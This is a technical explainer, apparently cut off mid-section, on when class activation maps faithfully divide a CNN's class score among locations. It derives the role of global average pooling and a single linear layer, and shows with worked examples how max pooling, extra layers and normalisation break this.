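# When class activation maps are valid: global average pooling, a linear output and an accurate model

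## What a class activation map is and the two conditions placed on it

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an input raised a neural network's score for a class. For example, if a network trained to recognize actions is given a photograph of a person brushing their teeth, the map for "brushing teeth" highlights the toothbrush. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the technique in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), with examples like this one. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues count it among the most widely used kinds of visual explanation and review 57 papers on maps of this type, some for networks quite unlike the original.

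People use class activation maps for two different jobs. One is inspection, where a doctor or an engineer checks whether a classifier relied on sensible evidence. The other is locating something without training on labels that give its location. Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025), in *Few Labels are all you need*, wanted to know when a household had run its dishwasher, but their training data held only the home's total electricity consumption and a label for whether the dishwasher had run at some point in a long period. They trained classifiers on those labels and read the timing off the class activation maps.

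Both jobs go wrong if the map is wrong, and the literature sets two conditions for using it. The network must average each of its last feature maps just before its output, and it must be accurate enough.

### From pixels to probabilities

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, most of which consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. It slides across the input, and at each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, give a simple example, a filter with three weights, each equal to one third. It produces a moving average when it slides along a series of measurements. Training produces less obvious weights,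 which make the filters respond to particular patterns.

The results for one filter, laid out by position, form a grid of activations called a feature map, or channel. Each later layer takes all the previous layer's feature maps as input. By the last convolutional layer, the grid is usually much coarser than the image. In GoogLeNet-GAP, one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, each a grid of 14 by 14. Each cell is a location, so this network has 196 locations (*N* = 196), each corresponding to a patch of the image. The activation of channel *k* at location (*x*, *y*) is usually written *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*). For a time series, the grid has one dimension and a location is a moment or short interval.

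Global average pooling (GAP) then replaces each feature map with its mean over all locations, written *F<sub>k</sub>*. In GoogLeNet-GAP, the 1,024 feature maps become 1,024 numbers. Each number measures how strongly its pattern was present in the whole image, but not where it appeared.

The linear output layer turns these averages into class scores. It has a weight *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* for each channel *k* and class *c*. The network multiplies each channel's average by its weight for class *c* and adds up the results to get the class score *S<sub>c</sub>*, also called the logit. An active channel raises the score for "dome" if its weight for that class is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. GoogLeNet-GAP distinguishes 1,000 classes, so it computes 1,000 scores, using about a million weights.

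Finally, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

All the weights, in both the filters and the output layer, are learned in training. They usually start at random values. The training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels for a batch of examples, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The labels give the class of each example but not where in the image the evidence lies. Accuracy is the share of examples the trained model classifies correctly, measured on test data kept out of training.

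### How pooling became a way to make heatmaps

Most earlier image classifiers instead followed the last convolutional layer with one or more fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. A layer that takes a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 channels as input has 200,704 weights for each output, 196 times as many as one that takes only the channel averages. Layers of that size tend to overfit, which means they fit the peculiarities of the training examples and do worse on new ones.

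In 2013, Min Lin and colleagues proposed global average pooling as a replacement for the fully connected layers at the end of a network, in an architecture they named Network in Network. Averaging has no weights to fit, so it cannot overfit. They also thought it was easier to interpret than fully connected layers, which they regarded as a black box between the feature maps and the classes. Their last convolutional layer produced one feature map per class, and the average of each map went straight into the softmax.

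Two years later, Zhou and colleagues used global average pooling for another purpose. Earlier work, some of it their own, had shown that the filters of a classification network often act as object detectors, even without training on object locations. Fully connected layers lose this information about position, but Zhou and colleagues argued that a network ending in pooling can keep it usable up to the output. They put a linear layer between the pooling and the softmax so that each channel no longer has to represent a single class. A channel that responds to wheels, for example, can contribute to the scores for both "bus" and "bicycle".

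The output layer's weights measure how much each channel counts towards a class, and the feature maps, before pooling, show where each channel was active. Multiplying each whole feature map, instead of its average, by its weight for the class in question and adding the results gives a heatmap called the class activation map, *M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*). It has the coarse resolution of the feature maps, and Zhou and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the image for display. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the network as very complicated up to the last feature maps and only a linear model from there on.

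The weights differ from class to class, so an image has one map for each class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues show that the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. A class activation map is therefore always specific to a class, which need not be the correct one or the one the network chose.

To get class activation maps from AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of each network with a convolutional layer, pooling and a linear output, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million labelled images. Classification became worse by one or two percentage points in most cases, but the networks could now be used to locate objects. In a standard test of this, a model makes five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box around the object, and fails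 if no guess gets both right. GoogLeNet-GAP, the modified GoogLeNet, was trained without any boxes. With boxes drawn from its heatmaps, and some tuning of how to draw them, it failed on 37.1% of images. AlexNet trained on hand-drawn boxes failed on 34.2%, and the original GoogLeNet trained that way failed on 26.7%.

Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to time series, where the map is a curve that marks the parts of the series that count towards a class. They present this as a side benefit of choosing global average pooling. The two conditions appear together in the time series literature.

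### The two conditions

*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) adapts CAM to series with many parallel measurements, such as those from the sensors on a surgical robot. Its background section says that CAM "can only be used if" a global average pooling layer comes before the softmax classifier and "the model accuracy is high enough". It gives no accuracy threshold there and no reason for either condition. It then concludes from the two conditions that, among the standard architectures, only plain convolutional networks and ResNets (a deeper variety with connections that skip layers) can benefit from CAM. This conclusion concerns architecture and uses no accuracy figure.

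Several papers share the pooling condition. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, in their review four years earlier, restrict CAM to networks with a pooling layer before the softmax classifier, and so apply it to only two of the nine architectures they compare. They do not require the model to be accurate. One of the networks whose maps they print classified 83% of its test examples correctly, and they use its maps to suggest why it did worse than another network that reached 97%. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) also requires a global layer before the softmax. The formal definition in the smart-meter paper by Petralia and colleagues, including Boniol, requires a trained classifier with pooling between the final convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer, and does not mention accuracy.

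That definition is also more exact than the usual short form, "pooling before the softmax", which could describe a network with several further layers between the two. The method requires convolutional layers, then global average pooling, then a single linear output layer. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) calls this arrangement the "CAM architecture". The softmax matters less than the short form suggests, since Zhou and colleagues point out that the same technique works for regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a class.

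The accuracy condition has less support in earlier work. Zhou and colleagues say that a network must classify well to localise well, but their reason is that the test counts a box only if the class is also right. In their own results, the original GoogLeNet, which also ends in pooling, classified better than GoogLeNet-GAP (31.9% of first guesses wrong, against 35.0%) but localised worse (60.1% error, against 56.4%), probably because its 7 by 7 grid is too coarse. Boniol and colleagues are more cautious later in their paper, where they *assume* that the network has to be accurate enough for their map to be "meaningful" and test the assumption by experiment.

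### What "valid" can mean

A class activation map can be "meaningful" or "valid" in two senses. The first is that it shows what the model's own computation used, which is usually called being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and they insist on separating this from how convincing the interpretation seems to people. The second sense is that the map points to the evidence that really marks the class, such as the diseased tissue, the bird, or the minutes when the dishwasher was running. Eshghi and colleagues make much the same distinction for heatmaps, separating faithfulness from localisation, which they measure by comparing the map with boxes, outlines or expert annotations.

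Suppose a network has learned to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from a small marker that one hospital, with many pneumonia patients, places in the corner of its films. The marker is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the data but is not what the label means. A map that highlights the marker is faithful to the model, so it is useful for inspecting the model but not for finding the pneumonia. A map that highlights the lungs would look far better to a radiologist but would misdescribe the model.

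The founding papers mix the two senses. Zhou and colleagues define the map as indicating the regions "used by the CNN" to identify a category, which is a claim about faithfulness, but they score it against boxes around objects, which measures localisation. Boniol and colleagues similarly look for the features behind the model's decision, but test their maps against the positions of patterns they planted in the data. A poor score on such a test could mean that the map misrepresents what the model used, or that the model relied on something other than the planted pattern.

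The pooling condition is about faithfulness, because it concerns how the model gets from the feature maps to a class score, not whether that class is correct. That alone does not establish that CAM is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting any model's built-in interpretability without checking it. They cite attention weights in language models, which many researchers had accepted as explanations until others tested them. For CAM, we can check faithfulness with algebra, at least as far back as the last feature maps.

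It is harder to say what the accuracy condition ensures. Accuracy compares a model's answers with the true labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that true labels should play no part in judging faithfulness, because one should be able to interpret a model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones. If they are right, low accuracy cannot by itself make a map unfaithful. It could easily make a map useless for finding things, since a model that has not learned what distinguishes the classes is unlikely to respond to the right part of the input. But high accuracy does not guarantee a useful map either, since the network that relies on the hospital marker may score very well on test films from the same hospitals.

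Finding that accurate models tend to have better-looking maps would not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model's decisions by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The explanations would look better when the model does better, and they would help users make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

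## How pooling and a linear output make the map add up to the class score

In a network with the CAM architecture, the mean of a class activation map over all its locations equals the class score, apart from a constant that is the same for every input. This is the reason for the pooling condition. The proof is a few lines of addition and multiplication.

### An example with four locations

Imagine a network that distinguishes dogs from cats. Its last convolutional layer has two channels, each a 2-by-2 grid. For one photograph, channel 1 has an activation of 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 has an activation of 2 at both locations on the right and 0 on the left. The output weights for "dog" are 1 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2. For "cat", they are −0.5 and 1.

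The network first averages each channel. Both means are 1, so the score for "dog" is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the score for "cat" is −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.5, and the network predicts "dog".

To get the maps, we apply the same weights to the activations at each location instead of to the means. At the top left, for example, the map for "dog" has the value 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
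|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Map for "dog" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Map for "cat" | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The mean of each map is the score for its class. There are four locations, so each contributes a quarter of its map value to that score. The top left contributes 1 of the 1.5 points for "dog", the two locations on the right contribute 0.25 each, and the bottom left contributes nothing.

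### The derivation

The general case follows the same steps. A linear output layer usually also adds a constant to each class score, called the bias and written *b<sub>c</sub>*, which the network learns along with the weights. The class score is then

*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *F<sub>k</sub>* + *b<sub>c</sub>*

where Σ<sub>*k*</sub> means the sum over all channels. Global average pooling makes *F<sub>k</sub>* the mean of channel *k* over the *N* locations, so we can write that mean out:

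*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

There are now two sums, one over channels and one over locations. Both have finitely many terms, and each term is just a weight times an activation, divided by *N*. The order of adding does not matter, just as the total of a table is the same whether one adds it up by rows or by columns. Adding over the channels first gives

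*S<sub>c</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> [Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)] + *b<sub>c</sub>*

The part in square brackets is the class activation map, *M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*). Therefore

*S<sub>c</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

and each location contributes *M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*)/*N* to the score.

Each part of the architecture permits one step of the derivation. Averaging gives every location the same weight, 1/*N*, so we can move it to the front of both sums. Linearity lets us split the score into a separate part for each location. If the output layer squared the means before adding them, the score would contain products of activations at different locations, which couldn't be assigned to either location alone. Because only one layer follows the pooling, a single learned weight connects each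 channel to each class, and we can read it from the trained model.

Global average pooling preserves linearity because it is itself linear. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) compares it to a fully connected layer whose weights are fixed in advance, with all the non-zero weights equal.

A map can average to the class score without showing where the evidence was, as a map with 1.5 in every cell would for "dog". Each cell of a class activation map, by contrast, depends only on the activations at its own location and on the model's weights. If we set both channels to zero at the top left, the score for "dog" falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and this drop of 1 equals the contribution that the map gives for that location. Setting several locations to zero lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, because nothing after the last feature maps makes one location's contribution depend on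 another's.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* compares this kind of explanation to interpreting a linear regression. In the model *y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the coefficients show how the model works in general, and the products *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> show how it reached a particular prediction. A class activation map consists of such products, grouped by location.

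### Sums, means and the bias

The formulas differ slightly in the founding papers. Zhou and colleagues describe the pooling as an average but write it as a sum, so the map's values add up to the score instead of averaging to it. Wang and colleagues do the same for time series, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues say they omit the denominator for simplicity. Other papers keep the denominator. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025), which applies the method to microscope slides, is one of them.

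The two versions differ by a factor of *N*, which is the same at every location, so the pattern of the map does not change. The factor matters when someone takes the map values as contributions to the score. The cells of the map for "dog" add up to 6, but a network that averages gives "dog" a score of 1.5. For GoogLeNet-GAP, which has a 14 by 14 grid, the map values would overstate each contribution by a factor of 196.

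Zhou and colleagues also set the bias to zero, because they found it had "little to no impact" on classification performance. The map works equally well with a bias. If the example network had a bias of 0.3 for "dog", the dog score would rise by 0.3 for every photograph, to 1.8 for this one, but no map would change. The bias is the score the network would give if every activation in the last feature maps were zero, so it does not belong to any location.

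*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) leaves the bias out of the map, so the map's mean is the score minus the bias. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) adds the whole bias at every location, so the mean equals the full score. Adding the bias shifts every cell by the same amount, which can change which cells are negative but not their ranking.

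### What a negative cell means

The map for "cat" has the value −2 at the top left. Channel 1 is active there and has a negative weight for "cat", so this location lowers the class score. The reduction is 0.5 after dividing by the number of locations. If both channels were zero there, the score would be 1 instead of 0.5. In many networks, the last non-linear function sets negative activations to zero, so if the map includes no bias, a negative cell can only come from negative weights.

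A negative cell is evidence against the class, but not always evidence for a particular alternative. In the example, the top left counts against "cat" and for "dog". In a network with more classes, a channel that responds to brickwork, for example, could have negative weights for both "cat" and "dog".

A cell can be zero because neither channel is active there, as in the bottom left, or because evidence for and against the class cancels out. For example, a location with an activation of 2 in channel 1 and 1 in channel 2 would get zero on the map for "cat", because −0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 0.

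In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) use heatmaps with green for the parts of a series that support the predicted class (positive values) and red for the parts that count against it (negative values). In one example, the model correctly identified a washing machine from its electricity use, but some short spikes in consumption counted against that class, apparently because the model had learned to associate high spikes with tumble dryers. These heatmaps come from a modified output stage and are not class activation maps, but the signs have the same meaning.

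### Classifying each location before averaging

The derivation also shows that pooling and the linear layer commute. The network would get the same class scores if it applied the linear layer at each location first and then averaged the results. However, applying the softmax at each location before averaging would generally give different probabilities.

Karjauv concludes that an ordinary classifier with global average pooling is equivalent to a model that classifies every location separately and averages the scores. Karjauv took five networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied each one's output layer at every location. For more than 90% of the test images, the correct class had the highest score in at least one location overlapping the object. This is a lenient test. In one of the networks, a ResNet-50, the correct class came first in only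 about a third of the locations on the object, and the other locations still have the same weight in the average.

Some work on time series overlooks this equivalence. Early and colleagues say that models that classify each time point and then average inherently make predictions for individual time points, while models that average and then classify do not. Rehman and Mondal (2026) go further in *SEA-Net*, writing that when a model averages first, "no per-time-point prediction exists", and that the model therefore can't show which parts of the series were decisive.

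A classifier with a linear output layer does not normally output a score for each time point, but you can compute one by applying that layer to the features at that point. Because the layer is linear, these scores average to exactly the class score the model gave. This is generally not true if the classifier has non-linear layers after the pooling.

Early and colleagues compute class activation maps from models that average first, as a baseline for their own method. They tested both on artificial series with planted patterns that define the classes, measuring how highly each method ranked the planted time points. Averaged over three networks, their method scored only slightly better, with 0.612 against 0.607 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one of the three, the class activation maps scored slightly better, with 0.707 against 0.704. Besides reversing the order of the two operations, the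 version of their method that they recommend multiplies the scores at each time point by a learned weight for how important that point is.

*Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2018) computes the weighted sum before averaging, by replacing the output layer with a 1×1 convolution. Each filter computes a weighted sum of all the channels at each location separately. With one filter per class and the same weights as the output layer, the resulting feature maps are the class activation maps, and averaging them gives the class scores. The network then produces the maps in the forward pass that computes its prediction, so they don't have to be constructed afterwards.

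Zhang and colleagues wanted the maps early because they use them in training. Their network has two classifiers. The map from the first marks the regions that contributed most, such as the head and hind legs of a horse. The network sets those regions to zero in the feature maps it passes to the second classifier, which therefore has to learn to recognise the horse from other parts, such as its forelegs. Together, the two maps cover more of the animal.

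Zhang and colleagues also compared two separately trained networks, one with the usual output layer and one with the 1×1 convolution. The maps were very similar. They attributed the small differences to randomness in training, which leaves the networks with slightly different weights; identical weights would produce identical maps.

### Time series and other inputs

The derivation does not depend on the grid having two dimensions. For a time series, a location is a time step *t*, and the map is

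*M<sub>c</sub>*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*t*)

The map's mean over all time steps is again the class score minus the bias. The table above also applies if its four columns are four successive time steps instead of the four corners of a photograph.

Wang and colleagues introduced this version. The filters in their networks move along the series one step at a time, and no layer shortens the series by pooling before the end, so the map has a value for every time step. If the last feature maps are shorter than the series, Wang and colleagues stretch the map to fit. On one benchmark dataset, the map was highest at a sharp drop in the series for one class and along a plateau in the middle for another.

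In *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles*, a location is one tile of a very large microscope image. Some of its networks are transformers, which exchange information between tiles through attention instead of convolution. The same formula applies to them because the derivation starts from the last grid of activations, however the network computed it. Karjauv makes the same point about transformers for ordinary images, if they end in global average pooling and a linear layer.

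### A numerical check

Chapagai and colleagues tested the formula on a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with the CAM architecture, as part of a study of chest X-rays. Their network gives scores for 14 medical findings, and its last feature maps have 1,024 channels on a 10 by 10 grid. They computed the maps both in the usual way, from the output weights, and with Grad-CAM, a more general method that weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score.

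The gradient measures how much the score changes when an activation changes slightly. In the CAM architecture, raising one activation of channel *k* by 1 raises the channel's mean by 1/*N* and changes the score by *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*/*N*, wherever the activation is. Grad-CAM should therefore give the class activation map divided by *N*, with negative cells set to zero, as is usual for that method.

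On eight X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM multiplied by *N* matched the class activation map to within 0.0000153. The highest map value was 31.25, so the difference was about one part in two million, as expected from rounding. The two are algebraically equal, but a check like this can catch a mistake in the code, such as taking the activations from the wrong layer. A simpler check is to average the map, add the bias and compare the result with the class score.

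### A network with fixed output weights

In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) present FA-CNN, a network with no learned weights after the last feature maps. They assign *R* channels to each class and score the class by averaging its channels over all locations. This is equivalent to an output layer with a weight of 1/*R* for the class's own channels and 0 for all others, so the class activation map is the average of the class's *R* feature maps. The original Network in Network is the case *R* = 1. In both designs, each channel can serve only one class.

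The maps of FA-CNN have no negative cells because its activations and weights cannot be negative, so no location can lower the score of any class. A location can count against a class only indirectly, through normalization. Farvardin and Chapman divide each score by the total for all classes instead of using a softmax, so evidence that raises the score for "dog" reduces the share for "cat".

### Any weights will do

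The derivation doesn't depend on the values of the output weights, the labels, the training procedure or the accuracy of the model. It therefore applies both to FA-CNN, which fixes its output weights in advance, and to networks that learn them, as most others do. If we replace the weights for "dog" in the example with two arbitrary numbers, −3 and 7, the score becomes −3 × 1 + 7 × 1 = 4. The map becomes −12 at the top left, 14 at both locations on the right and 0 at the bottom left, and its mean is also 4.

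The derivation applies to any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. It proves that, for any input and any class, the class activation map divides the class score, minus the bias, exactly among the locations of the last feature maps. This holds regardless of the network's accuracy, even if its weights are random.

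## What fails when the network ends in something else

A class activation map divides the class score among locations only when the network computes that score with global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. A network that ends differently computes the score with a different formula. Some of these scores can still be divided exactly among locations, but this requires a different map, and others cannot be divided exactly.

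Short statements of the pooling condition can omit the requirement that the pooling be an average. For example, *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* requires a "global representative layer", which could also be global max pooling, and the derivation fails for max pooling.

The examples below reuse the small network for dogs and cats. Channel 1 is 4 at the top left, channel 2 is 2 at both locations on the right, and all other activations are 0. Unless stated otherwise, the weights for "dog" are 1 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2.

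### Flattening into one linear layer

A network can leave out pooling altogether. It then places all the activations of the last feature maps in one long list, which is known as flattening, and feeds the list to a linear output layer. Each class has a separate weight for every channel at every location, *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*(*x*, *y*), and the score is

*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*(*x*, *y*) *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

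This score still divides exactly among locations, because the inner sum depends only on the activations at (*x*, *y*). Global average pooling is the special case in which a channel has the same weight, *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*/*N*, at every location.

The CAM formula fails here because it needs one weight per channel, and the network has *N* for each channel. Suppose the weight of channel 1 for "dog" is 0.25 everywhere, and that of channel 2 is 1 at the top right, −1 at the bottom right and 0 on the left. The top left then contributes 1, the top right 2 and the bottom right −2, so the score is 1. The obvious way to get a single weight for channel 2 is to average its four weights, which gives 0. The resulting map is blank on the right, even though the strongest evidence both for and against "dog" is there.

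If a network flattens its feature maps, the CAM formula does not apply, but multiplying each activation by its own weight still gives an exact map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* proves that its method, HiResCAM, does this for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, with or without pooling.

### Several fully connected layers

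Further layers after the pooling or flattening cause a deeper problem. With global average pooling and two fully connected layers, the score is

*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub><sup>c</sup>* ReLU(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *u<sub>jk</sub>* *F<sub>k</sub>* + *a<sub>j</sub>*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

Here *j* indexes the outputs of the first layer, *u* and *a* are that layer's weights and biases, and *v* are the second layer's weights. ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, can make the effect of one channel depend on the values of the others. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer with weights Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub><sup>c</sup>* *u<sub>jk</sub>*, and CAM would work as before.

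Suppose the score for "dog" is ReLU(*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> − 1.5) and both channel means are 1, so the score is 0.5. If we remove either channel, the sum inside the brackets falls to −0.5 and the score falls to 0. Each channel therefore accounts for the whole 0.5, and the two losses add up to 1, twice the score.

The same happens with locations. Setting the top left to zero removes channel 1 and lowers the score by 0.5. Setting just one of the two locations on the right to zero halves the mean of channel 2, which brings the sum to 0 and also lowers the score by 0.5. Each of the three locations could therefore be credited with the entire score. We could divide the 0.5 among them by some rule, such as equal shares, but that rule would be our choice, not part of the network's computation.

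There is also no weight *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* to put into the CAM formula. Multiplying the weights of the two layers and ignoring the ReLU would give both channels a weight of 1. The map would then be 4 at the top left, 2 at both locations on the right and 0 at the bottom left. For a photograph with all the activations half as large, the map would keep its pattern, with a mean of 1, but the score would be 0, and setting any location to zero would leave the score at 0. The map would show evidence for "dog" that had no effect on the score.

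MobileNetV3, a family of small networks for phones, has this kind of ending. *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv3*, from the widely used software library PyTorch, applies global average pooling, a linear layer, a non-linear function called Hardswish and then a second linear layer. In the larger version, these layers turn 960 channel averages into 1,280 intermediate values and then 1,000 class scores. The network pools before its softmax but lacks the CAM architecture.

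Karjauv tested how much a non-linear output stage changes the class predictions at each location. The test used two versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one with a single linear output layer and one with three layers separated by ReLUs, and applied each version's whole output stage at every location. The three-layer version classified slightly more images correctly (71.4%, against 70.5%), but it ranked the correct class first at only 16.3% of the locations on the object, against 52.8% for the linear version.

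Karjauv suggests that the three-layer version relies on feature combinations that exist only after pooling. An ear in one place and a tail in another may together indicate a dog, although neither is enough alone. A linear output layer can add up these clues but cannot give extra weight to their appearing together.

In a small transformer, the same change lowered the figure only slightly, from 49.7% to 47.4%. Karjauv attributes this to attention, which lets the patches of an image exchange information before the pooling. These percentages measure localisation, and good localisation does not guarantee that the local scores average to the class score. With a non-linear output stage, they generally do not in either network.

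### Max pooling and other ways to pool

Global max pooling replaces each feature map with its largest value instead of its mean. The score is

*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* max<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

In the example, the largest values are 4 and 2, so the score for "dog" is 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If the activation of channel 1 at the top right rises from 0 to 3, the channel's largest value is still 4 and the score is still 5. But the CAM formula raises the map there from 1 to 4, which ties it with the top left as the strongest location.

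| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 after the change | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CAM formula for "dog" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Max-pooling map for "dog" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the score if the location is zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the top right to zero would not change the score, because channel 1 would still have its 4 at the top left and channel 2 would still have its 2 at the bottom right.

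Alameda-Pineda, Pilzer and colleagues (2017), in *Viraliency*, give a map formula for max pooling. They wanted to predict which images would spread on social networks and to find the parts of each image responsible. Their formula keeps the largest value in each feature map, sets all others to zero and applies the output weights. The fourth row of the table shows the result, using the top right value to break the tie in channel 2. Its values add up to 5, the correct score.

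Even so, this map is less informative than a class activation map in a network with average pooling. It assigns 4 points to the top left, but setting that location to zero lowers the score by only 1, because the 3 at the top right becomes the new maximum. With average pooling, setting a location to zero always lowers the score by exactly that location's contribution.

Top-*N* pooling lies between the two. It averages the largest few values in each feature map and ignores the rest. If *n<sub>k</sub>* is how many values it uses from channel *k*, and *T<sub>k</sub>* is the set of locations where they occur, the score is

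*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* (1/*n<sub>k</sub>*) Σ<sub>(*x*,*y*) in *T<sub>k</sub>*</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

Using one value per channel gives max pooling, and using all of them gives average pooling. The map of Alameda-Pineda and colleagues keeps the activations in *T<sub>k</sub>*, sets the others to zero and applies the output weights. The plain CAM formula would also include the activations that the pooling discarded.

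Their network also learns a separate *n<sub>k</sub>* for each channel, so that some channels can respond to a single spot and others to a wide area, but their map formula leaves out the factor 1/*n<sub>k</sub>*. If *n<sub>k</sub>* is the same for every channel, the omission only rescales the map. Otherwise it exaggerates the channels that average more values. For example, with one value from channel 1 and two from channel 2, the score for "dog" is still 5, but the map's values are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. Dividing each channel's activations by its own *n<sub>k</sub>* corrects this.

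*FlexPooling with Simple Auxiliary Classifiers in Deep Networks* (2026) replaces global average pooling with a weighted average that the network learns, and reports better classification with ResNets of several sizes. If the pooling gives each location a weight *α*(*x*, *y*), the score is

*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *α*(*x*, *y*) *M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

The correct map is then the class activation map multiplied by *α* at each location. Without that factor, a location with almost no weight in the pooling could look like the most important one. If the pooling weights also differ between channels, they have to go inside the sum over channels. If the network computes the weights separately for each image, removing one location can change the weights of the others. The contributions then still add up, but they no longer equal the losses from removing each location.

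### Average or max pooling for finding objects

Maxime Oquab and colleagues used max pooling to place a point on each object. Zhou and colleagues later used average pooling to draw boxes, and compared the two methods by training a version of GoogLeNet with each. Classification was similar, with 35.0% of first guesses wrong for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling. Average pooling was somewhat better at localisation, with an error of 56.40% on first guesses, against 57.78% for max pooling, and 43.00% with five guesses, against 45.26%.

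Their explanation is that average and max pooling reward different things during training. A low activation anywhere on the object reduces the average, so the network does better if it responds to all the parts that distinguish the object. Max pooling uses only the strongest response, so a network that already recognises dogs by their noses gains nothing from responding to their legs as well.

This is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The gap is small, and the slightly better classification may explain part of it, because a box counts only if the class is also right. The experiment compares how well the maps cover objects, so it does not affect the case against using the CAM formula with max pooling, because the formula would misstate the score even if the boxes were excellent.

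### Normalisation between pooling and output

ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, comes close to the CAM architecture. It ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, but PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* places a layer normalisation between them. For each image, this step takes the channel averages, subtracts their mean *μ* and divides by their standard deviation *σ*, a measure of their spread. It then multiplies each result by a learned number *γ<sub>k</sub>* and adds another, *β<sub>k</sub>*. The score becomes

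*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* [*γ<sub>k</sub>* (*F<sub>k</sub>* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β<sub>k</sub>*] + *b<sub>c</sub>*

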